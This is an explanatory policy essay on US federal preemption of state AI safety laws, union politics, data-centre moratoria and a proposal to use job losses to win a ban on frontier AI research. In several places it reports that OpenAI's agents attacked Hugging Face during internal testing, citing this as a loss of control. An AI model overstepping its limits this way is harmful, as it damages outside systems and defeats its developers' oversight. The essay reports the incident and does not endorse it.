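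A federal law could also protect developers from the federal government. On 12 June the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Bullock notes that the government used powers not designed for AI and gave the company no due process. A developer might accept regular audits in return for a right to a hearing before it loses its main product.

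Smaller AI companies fall below the thresholds in the frontier laws, so they would gain little if Congress overrode those laws. Their problem is that rules on chatbots, hiring tools and medical software vary from state to state. As a hypothetical example, if complying cost $50,000 in each of 40 states, a company with $10 million in revenue would spend $2 million, a fifth of its revenue.

Venture capital firms bear these costs across all the start-ups they own, so they can justify a lobbying campaign that no single start-up could afford. Investors in large technology companies also follow the politics closely. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) reports a $2.5 trillion sell-off in technology shares in the days after the November midterm elections. Investors had other reasons to worry about a Democratic Congress, including its plans for data centres, so the sell-off does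 not measure how much they value preemption.

Businesses that only use AI, such as hospitals and retailers, care about the rules on using it. According to the law firm McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026), the June draft's requirements would not apply to most of them. The draft would also leave them subject to California's limits on automated dismissals. The US Chamber of Commerce had backed the broader moratorium, according to S&P Global (2025). Each time the sponsors narrow an override to placate unions, they give employers less reason to lobby for it.

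### Lobbying and campaign money

The industry's campaign has relied partly on economic forecasts. S&P Global cites an estimate from the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, that a ten-year pause in state rules would save the federal government $600 billion, or $60 billion a year. Washington collects about 17 cents of each dollar the economy produces, so if most of the savings came as tax revenue, output would have to be some $350 billion a year higher, or more than 1%. A pause in state AI laws might speed up investment, but an effect that large needs much better evidence than a trade group's forecast.

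Companies have also paid for election campaigns. Leading the Future, a political committee that wants one light national standard, announced in August 2025 that it had more than $100 million. Its backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta set up its own committees.

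On the other side, Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who co-founded the group, also leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, a safety group that has campaigned against broad preemption. Both sides therefore had money from a leading AI developer or its executives, though Leading the Future's opening sum was about five times as large.

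Leading the Future supports candidates of both parties, so the Democrats' victory in November was not simply a defeat for it. But Congress had not passed the override of state AI laws it wanted by election day, and senators of the new majority were soon competing over how to regulate AI. Money may be better at deterring legislators from sponsoring strict bills than at changing their votes on a subject that voters have begun to notice. A Quinnipiac poll found that 91% of Americans want the country to establish safety guardrails for AI, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026).

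### Building AI and using it

The June draft would freeze any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Development means what a developer does before deployment, such as choosing training objectives, training the model, and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. The official summary from Rep. Trahan's office, *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, says the freeze would not affect laws on use or deployment, laws that apply to everyone, or the common law, under which people can sue for negligence.

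Licensing and workplace rules would therefore mostly survive. A state could still decide who may offer therapy, require a driver in a taxi or make a manager review a dismissal, because none of these rules governs how developers build models. The three frontier safety laws would probably fall, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) also concludes.

Some laws fall between these: they appear to regulate use, but a company can obey them only by changing how it trains its model. Bullock expects courts to look at what such a law does, not just at its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the US Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling meat from certain pigs because it worked as an order to slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could regulate. By the same reasoning, a ban on selling chatbots that behave in a certain way might count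 as an order to the people who train them.

Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly override parts of a Texas law against building AI to produce child sexual abuse material, Colorado's law on automated decisions, and some California privacy rules on similar systems. It is unclear whether the draft would override child-safety laws like Idaho's, because they regulate chatbot operators but may require retraining. The table applies the same reasoning to laws from the earlier disputes and compares the June draft with the narrower bill that Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July.

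| State law | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Frozen for three years | Main duties overridden |
| Nevada's ban on programming AI to provide therapy | At risk, since programming is development | Probably survives |
| California's rules on chatbots and suicidal users | Uncertain | Probably survive |
| Illinois's requirement that therapists be licensed people | Probably survives | Survives |
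| California's limits on automated dismissal | Survive | Survive |
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | Mostly survives | Survives |

Nevada's and Illinois's laws have much the same purpose, but the June draft seriously threatens only Nevada's, because that law applies to the programmer. If the draft became law, professional associations would have good reason to ask legislators for rules on who may offer a service rather than rules on what AI companies may build.

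### What the sponsors offered workers

The June draft also had a chapter on work. Employers would have to say in mass-layoff notices whether AI was a substantial factor and estimate the percentage of job losses it caused. This goes further than the notice California adopted in September. The Department of Labor would publish job forecasts for at least 15 occupations and study a programme to help displaced workers, modelled on past aid for workers who lost their jobs to imports.

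Unions still objected. The draft offered displaced workers information and a study but no money, and its freeze would have left courts to decide what counts as building AI and what counts as using it. Unions had also won most of their AI laws in state legislatures. Three years is a long time to give up even part of their ability to pass state laws when nobody knows which jobs AI will be able to do by 2029.

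### The July bill

On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, which drops the chapter on work and narrows the override. The *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office explains that states could no longer impose new duties on developers concerning openness about catastrophic risks, outside audits of those risks, or incident reporting. The bill expressly leaves states free to regulate use, protect minors and set terms for their own purchases of AI. The summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the override's targets.

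The federal duties would be stricter in several respects than the state laws they replaced. Large developers would need a yearly independent audit, and the largest would also need continuing assessment by an organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. The department could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The first suspension would last 45 days and could be followed by renewable periods of 90 days, and the developer could demand a hearing. Fines could reach $1 million a day for most violations and $10 million a day for defying a suspension.

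The bill would also make loss of control and the theft of model weights reportable even if nobody was hurt. If it had been in force, OpenAI would probably have had to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face, which did not meet California's reporting threshold. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and one of the bill's sponsors, cited the attack when the bill was introduced, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Obernolte's office.

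Federal rules could also be more effective because the Commerce Department could set minimum standards for safety disclosures and auditors, and enforce them with expertise that no state has. Bullock points out that xAI satisfies SB 53 with a bare outline of its safety practices, and that auditors chosen and paid by AI companies will tend to compete by being lenient. Whether the department would set and enforce such standards depends on who runs it, and Bullock notes that the current secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally been sceptical about AI safety.

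The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also has gaps. It seems to stop states from requiring reports of safety incidents "involving an AI model" of any size, but only frontier developers would have to report to the federal government. Officials could raise the computing threshold that defines a frontier model but not lower it as training becomes more efficient, and states could do little to fill the gap. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* adds that whistleblowers would have no channel for reporting violations.

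### A bargain that spares the insiders

The July bill would preserve the state laws that protect union members, licensed professionals and musicians, so these groups would have little reason to keep opposing the override. Unions endorsed SB 53 but made little effort to defend its details. If their main concern is protecting jobs, they could drop their opposition and lose almost nothing.

There is some evidence that people have offered such a bargain, but none that unions have negotiated one. In 2025 Cruz offered protection for artists and children in return for freezing most other state AI laws, with no federal safety rules to replace them. That deal would have been the most damaging to safety, and it collapsed because the people it was meant to satisfy did not trust its wording. The July bill is worded more carefully, but its sponsors credited researchers, experts and civil society groups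 with improving it and did not mention labour.

Safety organisations may instead be the first group to accept a compromise. Bullock wrote in July that most of them would support the June draft or stay neutral if it clearly overrode only the state frontier laws and replaced them with strong federal ones. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, called the revised bill "the strongest ai safety proposal to date" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases, and praised its narrower preemption. Child-safety groups and unions could then lose an ally in the next fight over preemption.

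A compromise of this kind could leave the public safer if the federal rules are enforced and Congress keeps them up to date. The updating is more doubtful than the enforcement. States have passed frontier laws much faster than Congress has, and the summary of the July bill mentions no expiry date for the override. An expiry date, like the one in the June draft, would at least force Congress to revisit the subject before extending the override.

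### The new Congress

The FRONTIER Act went to committee on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no later action. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Axios predicted in June that they would prefer their own framework to Trahan's deal with Obernolte.

Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wrote to the two candidates for Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, asking for a plan to regulate AI from their first day as leader (Sen. Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He calls for outside evaluation of models and raises the idea of banning AI systems that improve themselves without human control. He also mentions young people losing entry-level jobs, but he does not say what should happen to state laws. Van Hollen replied with a plan to require independent evaluation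 of leading AI companies and hold developers liable, according to Giella (2026).

According to Hickenlooper, Democrats could hold as many as 56 Senate seats. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster, and Trump, who wants state laws overridden, can veto any bill that passes. Supporters of preemption therefore still have bargaining power, and Democrats' union allies would object least if the party conceded the state frontier safety laws.

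## The proposal to turn job losses into limits on frontier AI

Unions have done little to defend frontier safety laws so far, but that might change if AI put millions of their members out of work. Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, propose using such a crisis to win an enforceable international ban on research into the most powerful AI. The ban could be temporary, to give researchers time to learn how to control such systems. Sterri and Skjelbred think angry workers are more likely to win a ban than a small group of safety experts.

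### From lost jobs to a ban

Their paper responds to three other philosophers, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who suggested letting AI accidents happen and using them to win support for a ban. Sterri and Skjelbred object that this would mean tolerating serious harm for an uncertain benefit. A useful accident would also have to frighten governments without being catastrophic, and it might never come, because a dangerous model could behave well until it was too powerful to stop. Job losses seem to them more likely, and harder for companies to dismiss as a technical fault. Their argument runs as follows:

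1. AI replaces workers faster than they can find or train for other jobs. Some give up on retraining because they expect AI to take the next job too.
2. Displaced workers become angry, as the Luddites did when machines took over textile work, and they direct their anger at AI.
3. Unions gain allies among small business owners and employers' organisations that also face heavy losses, which would make this a cross-class coalition.
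4. Labour movements put pressure on many governments at once, including in countries where workers only expect to lose their jobs.
5. Governments freeze AI at a level where it cannot threaten more jobs. This also prevents the development of models that could threaten humanity.

The argument depends on jobs disappearing quickly. If they disappear slowly, new jobs appear, governments calm protests with small concessions, and people who fall behind may blame themselves for not learning new skills. Sterri and Skjelbred write that "workers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion." They therefore suggest that safety advocates might, in the short run, support faster automation and oppose policies that soften its effects, such as labour protections, taxes on the use of AI and a universal basic income.

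In *Position: AI Safety should prioritize the Future of Work*, Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025) argue that AI safety should include this kind of help, and they recommend comprehensive support for workers during the transition.

### Harm, timing and secrecy

Sterri and Skjelbred admit that their strategy is ethically dubious. In its defence, they point out that people generally accept a firm's right to replace workers with machines, largely because automation benefits almost everyone in the long run. But that right doesn't justify an advocate in trying to stop the dismissed workers from getting income support. The defence also relies on long-run benefits, some of which the ban would prevent.

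Unrest could also make a catastrophe more likely. Sterri and Skjelbred mention unemployed experts who might help with attacks, voters who might turn to authoritarian leaders, and rising tension between countries. Let *q* be the amount by which withholding support from workers raises the chance of a ban, *d* the amount by which a ban would lower the risk of catastrophe, and *m* the risk added by the extra unrest. The strategy makes people safer only if

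*q* × *d* > *m*.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a ban would cut the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 4%, and that withholding support would raise the chance of a ban from 5% to 10%. Withholding support would then lower the overall risk by 0.3 percentage points. If the resulting unrest raised the risk by more than that, withholding support would harm the workers and increase the overall risk.

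Dangerous models might also arrive before mass unemployment does. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that such models cost so much to build that investors will want to see profitable products along the way, so job losses should come first. But they also argue that a ban on using AI would not be enough, because investors could keep funding research while they waited for a way around it. If investors are that patient, they may also fund a dangerous model before its predecessors have replaced many workers. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal testing, while economists still disagreed about whether AI was reducing employment among young people. The attack did not threaten humanity, but it shows that a company can lose control of its systems before mass unemployment arrives.

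Unions would be unlikely to trust safety advocates who had helped speed up their members' dismissal. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore imagine dividing the work, so that some advocates accelerate automation while others build the coalition against it. They leave open whether anyone could organise this without the plan becoming public and failing as a result, but their journal article has already made the idea available to unions.

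A more modest version of the proposal would avoid most of these problems. Safety advocates could support help for displaced workers now and be ready to campaign with them if job losses came quickly. They would have nothing to hide, though they would give up the extra anger that hardship might produce.

### What threatened workers ask for

People who fear losing their jobs to AI could ask for money, training or limits on the technology. The proposal works only if enough of them want limits. In *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences*, Gallego, Kuo and colleagues (2022) found little evidence that at-risk workers in Spain were more likely to demand compensation. Those worried about displacement instead preferred policies to slow technological change.

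*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from an experiment by Anelli and colleagues. Workers watched videos of a chatbot performing the most frequent core task of their own occupation. The videos increased support for automation taxes and AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution.

Other surveys found more demand for compensation. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, cite research in which workers at risk from automation favoured income protection but not necessarily spending on skills. The findings may conflict less than they appear to, because a tax on robots discourages automation and raises money for displaced workers. Retraining appeals more to well-paid graduates who use technology at work, but they too become more supportive of compensation and protection once they fear for their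 own jobs.

Money would not satisfy everyone. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) reports a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in the UK, the United States, Denmark and India. Most workers said they would leave their job for a guaranteed income equal to their salary, but a fifth would stay even if offered 120% of it. That share was about the same among low and high earners. People who valued the work for its own sake were especially likely to refuse, so a basic income might not make up for what they would lose. However, the survey asked about leaving voluntarily, and workers already replaced by AI could not choose to stay.

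Jacobs also notes that people displaced by earlier technologies have shifted towards right-wing populist parties even where governments provided benefits. This counts against the idea that safety advocates must oppose income support to keep workers angry. It also suggests the anger may not be directed at the technology.

Persuading people that politicians should intervene is easier than getting them to act. In late 2024, Battiston and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy about AI and automation. They randomly assigned people to read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement from a fictitious politician, or no statement. The pessimistic statement, which predicted fewer jobs and promised to protect workers, raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points but had no significant effect on willingness to sign a petition.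 The optimistic and balanced statements each reduced that willingness by about 3 points.

Almost 43% of participants said they would sign one of three petitions, but only around 3% did. Of those who signed, 52% chose a balanced petition and 36% a pessimistic one. Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 participants again about two months later and found that the statements no longer affected policy preferences.

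The experiment does not rule out a mass movement after mass layoffs, because reading a short statement is very different from losing a job. But it suggests that safety advocates would struggle to build one in advance by warning people about AI. Battiston and colleagues also cite evidence that voters respond less to promises to protect workers from automation than to promises to protect them from offshoring.

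### What politicians propose

Workers who want limits on AI also need politicians to propose them. Chueri and Törnberg studied how often politicians do this in 33 national parliaments, using 1,514,950 speeches from January 2023 to April 2026. They searched the speeches for AI and automation terms in many languages and found 19,411 candidates. They then used a language model, without giving it the speaker's party, to identify 5,317 speeches that linked AI to work. They also used it to classify whether each speech described AI as a threat or an opportunity and what response the speaker wanted.

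The model's labels for whether a speech concerned AI and work matched a human reader's in 97.8% of 538 cases. Agreement with a second reader was lower, at 85.8% of 190 cases chosen to be difficult. The table shows the responses the model found.

| Response | Examples | Share of mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Enablement and investment | Infrastructure, support for firms that adopt AI | 55.2% |
| Regulation and restriction | Safeguards, a voice for workers, moratoria, robot taxes | 21.8% |
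| Training | Reskilling, AI literacy | 20.6% |
| Compensation | Unemployment insurance, basic income, shorter working hours | 2.3% |

Few of the restrictions resemble a ban on frontier research. In an exploratory breakdown, 36.1% of the content on regulation concerned copyright and the protection of creative and media work, and 27.2% (about 6% of all responses) concerned safeguards against job loss. The rest concerned regulation compatible with innovation and rules on managing workers by algorithm. The sample excludes speeches about losing control of AI that never mention work, so the study probably misses some support for limits on research.

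Parties differed more over what AI means for workers than over how often they discussed it. About nine in ten radical-left speeches with a clear view described AI as a threat, and these parties mostly proposed regulation. Greens were evenly split between regulating AI and enabling it. Social democrats, the historic allies of unions, mentioned threats and opportunities about equally often but leaned towards enabling AI. Radical-right parties talked about AI much as the mainstream right did, although workers exposed to automation are more likely to support the radical right. If displaced workers turn to the radical right again, they may elect politicians who want AI to spread faster.

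Parties in government were also more favourable to AI than parties in opposition. That is a problem for the proposal, because governments would have to negotiate and enforce an international ban. A party that criticised AI in opposition might lose interest in limiting it once it was responsible for economic growth.

These speeches do not refute Sterri and Skjelbred, because their prediction concerns a rapid shock that had not happened by April 2026. Chueri and Törnberg acknowledge that visible job losses could change the debate. Their study covers only parliaments with usable records and measures what politicians said, not what they enacted, but it shows how far parties would have to move. The share of AI speeches that concerned work rose from 18.0% in 2023 to 33.8% in early 2026, but such speeches still made up well below 1% of all debate.

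### Choosing allies

Early in 2025, Leicht predicted in *AI Policy & Labor Politics* that jobs would come to dominate the politics of AI. Voters notice unemployment and care about it, and politicians have long been used to promising jobs. Leicht thought this would force safety advocates to choose among three options.

AI safety advocates could ally with the workers and firms that AI threatens, as they did when SAG-AFTRA supported SB 1047. This would suit advocates who want to slow development, but it would make it harder to persuade officials who want faster progress. They could instead ally with the companies and investors behind AI, since many safety advocates also expect great benefits from it if developers can make it safe. But if the public turned against AI, the safety agenda could suffer along with the industry.

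Or they could stay out of the fight and offer technical proposals to both sides. Leicht doubts this would be enough to secure demanding measures such as slowing development, because neither side would take political risks for a cause it did not see as its own. A single organisation that joined one side could also make the others look partisan.

Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground*, propose that people worried about catastrophe and people worried about present harms such as surveillance agree on particular policies without agreeing on the reasons for them. The two groups often attack each other, but both could support independent audits, a public record of AI incidents and clear liability for harm. California's labour federation and several safety groups formed this kind of alliance when they endorsed SB 53. The alliance required little of either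 side, which may be why it was possible.

A ban on frontier research would need allies with a stronger interest in caution. One contributor to *Could unions be an underrated driver for AI safety policy?*, an online discussion, argues that workers have better incentives than managers. A company that releases a powerful model keeps much of the profit, while everyone bears the risk. Employees who own no stock in the company gain less from the release and may lose their jobs to the product. Unions also routinely bargain for job security, which could make employees more willing to report dangers.

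This gives workers less reason to take risks, but a catastrophe would hurt them no more than it would hurt their managers. If workers are cautious because they fear losing their jobs, a job guarantee could remove their reason for caution. Others in the discussion doubted that unions would be cautious at all. One had found, from a small number of conversations, that staff at the leading AI companies worried less about safety than their managers did. Another expected a union of AI workers to want its employers to sell aggressively, and compared it to unions in the fossil-fuel industry. A union that slowed one company might also let a non-union competitor overtake it.

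Some people in AI safety worry that broad alliances conceal such differences. People at the same protest may want to save jobs, keep electricity cheap or stop anyone from building a machine more capable than humans. They can all support a pause, but they will disagree about when it should end. Politicians are also unlikely to adopt measures as demanding as an agreement with China to halt frontier development unless supporters understand the danger. People who join a coalition for other reasons may never come to understand it.

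### Unions and data centres

American unions have already had to decide whether to support a limit on AI development. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to pause the construction and upgrading of AI data centres. Sanders's office described the bill's purpose as slowing AI development "to give democracy a chance to catch up" (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). The House version had nine Democratic co-sponsors in June (Broadband Breakfast, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026).

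The bill gives each group in a broad alliance its own condition for ending the pause, which is meant to hold the alliance together. Under Sanders' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, before the pause could end, Congress would have to require federal approval of AI products before release, prevent AI from displacing workers and share the industry's wealth with the public. New data centres could not raise electricity bills or harm the environment, nearby communities could refuse them, and they would have to create union jobs. As written, no group could get its own condition met and leave the others with nothing, but a later Congress could repeal the pause once enough of its supporters had lost interest.

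The bill divided the labour movement despite the promise of union jobs. Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026) reports that the country's largest nurses' union endorsed it. The president of the flight attendants' union also wants a slowdown, but her union had not formally endorsed the bill by June. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, appeared with Sanders but said her union did not support a moratorium and was deferring to the AFL-CIO. Wilkins's *Unions Attack AI for Menacing Human Jobs* notes that the teachers' union had received $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, though this does not show that the money influenced its position.

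The AFL-CIO's June convention asked for data centres built with union labour, for technology companies to pay their share of energy and water costs, and for more safeguards at work. Construction unions were more satisfied with these demands than the flight attendants' president, who said they fell short. Bomey (2026), in *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off*, reports that construction unions support data centres, while the Teamsters and the AFL-CIO seek limits on how employers and vehicle operators use AI.

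Construction workers have a lot to lose from a pause. Mark McManus, president of the plumbers' and pipefitters' union, told Representative Frank Pallone in a letter opposing a national moratorium that the union works on more than 90% of the country's data centres (McManus, 2026). The electricians' union urged its roughly 900,000 members to lobby Congress against such bans. Fortune (2026) reports that national unions have negotiated labour agreements for large projects, including an Oracle and OpenAI campus in Michigan.

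In September, five construction unions joined OpenAI, SoftBank and the investment firm Blackstone in the American Infrastructure Alliance, which campaigns against data center moratoriums in seven states. This is also a cross-class coalition, but its workers want AI companies to build more data centers. *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight* (Nichols, 2026) lists the iron workers among the alliance's members, and a council of iron workers had supported SB 53 in California the year before. The two positions are compatible, since a company can publish a safety plan, as SB 53 requires, and still build data centers.

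The alliance's polling shows how easily opposition to data centres could fade. In Ohio, 67% of people viewed them unfavourably and 18% favourably. Those figures reversed when data centres came with promises to keep electricity costs low, create jobs and generate tax revenue. The alliance had an interest in that result, but many opponents plausibly care more about their bills than about AI.

Maine's unions withdrew their support for a bill to study restrictions on data centres after legislators added a temporary ban, and the governor vetoed the bill, according to E&E News' *Unions flex muscle as states weigh data center rules*. Jason Shedlock, the head of Maine's construction unions, objected when legislators dismissed the construction work as temporary. "The construction industry is about a string of temporary jobs," he said.

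In July, New York Governor Hochul ordered the country's first statewide halt to new data centre permits, until the state sets rules for the largest centres (Thibault, 2026, *New York contractors decry state’s data center moratorium, the nation’s first*). Alan Marzullo, the leader of an electricians' union local in the state, had urged opposition to moratorium legislation, arguing that it would send union jobs to other states.

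In *Should Blue-Collar Workers Care About AI Taking White-Collar Jobs?*, Arnet (2026) relates the split to an old argument about what unions are for. If a union exists to improve its own members' pay and conditions, electricians should support data centres and writers should oppose AI. But an electrician has a reason to help a software developer who may lose a job if all employees share one struggle. Arnet adds that white-collar workers did not always help when machines threatened manual jobs, so electricians may feel they owe them little. In *It's Time for Labor To Join the Fight Against Data Centers* (Portside, 2026), Stephen Lerner urged the whole labour movement to oppose data centres in November.

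Sterri and Skjelbred's proposal needs unions to cooperate across borders, but these unions disagree even though most of them belong to the same federation, the AFL-CIO. Marzullo's argument about losing jobs to other states would apply equally to other countries. The Sanders bill tries to deal with this by banning exports of AI computing equipment to countries without similar laws, but it could not stop those countries from making their own. A rapid loss of jobs might bring unions closer together, but it might also make construction work more valuable to the people who still had it.

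### Limits on use and limits on research

Most of the rules that unions have won or requested restrict how businesses use AI. An AI company could comply with rules that keep drivers in taxis and teachers in classrooms while training a much more capable model and running it on its own computers. Sterri and Skjelbred recognise this, and argue that a ban on deployment would be unlikely to stop dangerous research. They also expect that pressure to lift the ban would grow as the unreleased models improved. If the ban ended suddenly, businesses would adopt far more powerful systems at once, with less experience of how they fail, and the shock to employment would be greater.

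Limits on use could still slow research by reducing the revenue that pays for it. How much they would slow it depends on how long investors will wait for a profit, which is uncertain. The same uncertainty weakens the argument about timing.

A pause on new data centres comes closer to limiting research, because developers need computing power to train models. But the Sanders bill would let them keep training in existing data centres, and better methods would let them do more with the same equipment. One of the bill's conditions for ending the pause is that the government approve AI products before release. That requirement would not cover models that a company uses only internally, such as the unreleased OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face.

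The table compares four policies by their effects on different workers and on research.

| Policy | Worker whom a current model can replace | Worker whom only a future model could replace | Electrician who builds data centres | Research on stronger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on replacing workers with AI | Keeps the job | Keeps the job | May lose some work | Continues, perhaps with less money |
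| Pause on new data centres | Little protection | Some protection | Loses work | Slows down |
| Ban on training stronger models | No protection | Keeps the job | May lose some work | Stops, if governments can enforce the ban |
| Income support | Receives money if dismissed | Receives money if dismissed | No direct effect | Continues |

Workers who have already lost their jobs to AI would gain little from a ban on stronger models, because the model that replaced them would still be available. They have more reason to demand money or limits on how AI is used. A research ban would most benefit people whose jobs are still safe but might not be in a few years. Sterri and Skjelbred say workers may mobilise because they expect to lose their jobs, but people who are still employed have not yet suffered the loss that is supposed to make them act.

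Even a successful ban could divide its supporters later. Sterri and Skjelbred worry that a labour movement might stigmatise or prohibit research on alignment, for fear that it would lead to more systems that replace workers. They hope unions would allow this research to continue, so that governments could lift the ban once it was safe to do so. But a model that reliably does what its owner wants can still replace workers, so unions would still have their main reason to support the ban even if alignment research succeeded and safety advocates no longer had theirs.
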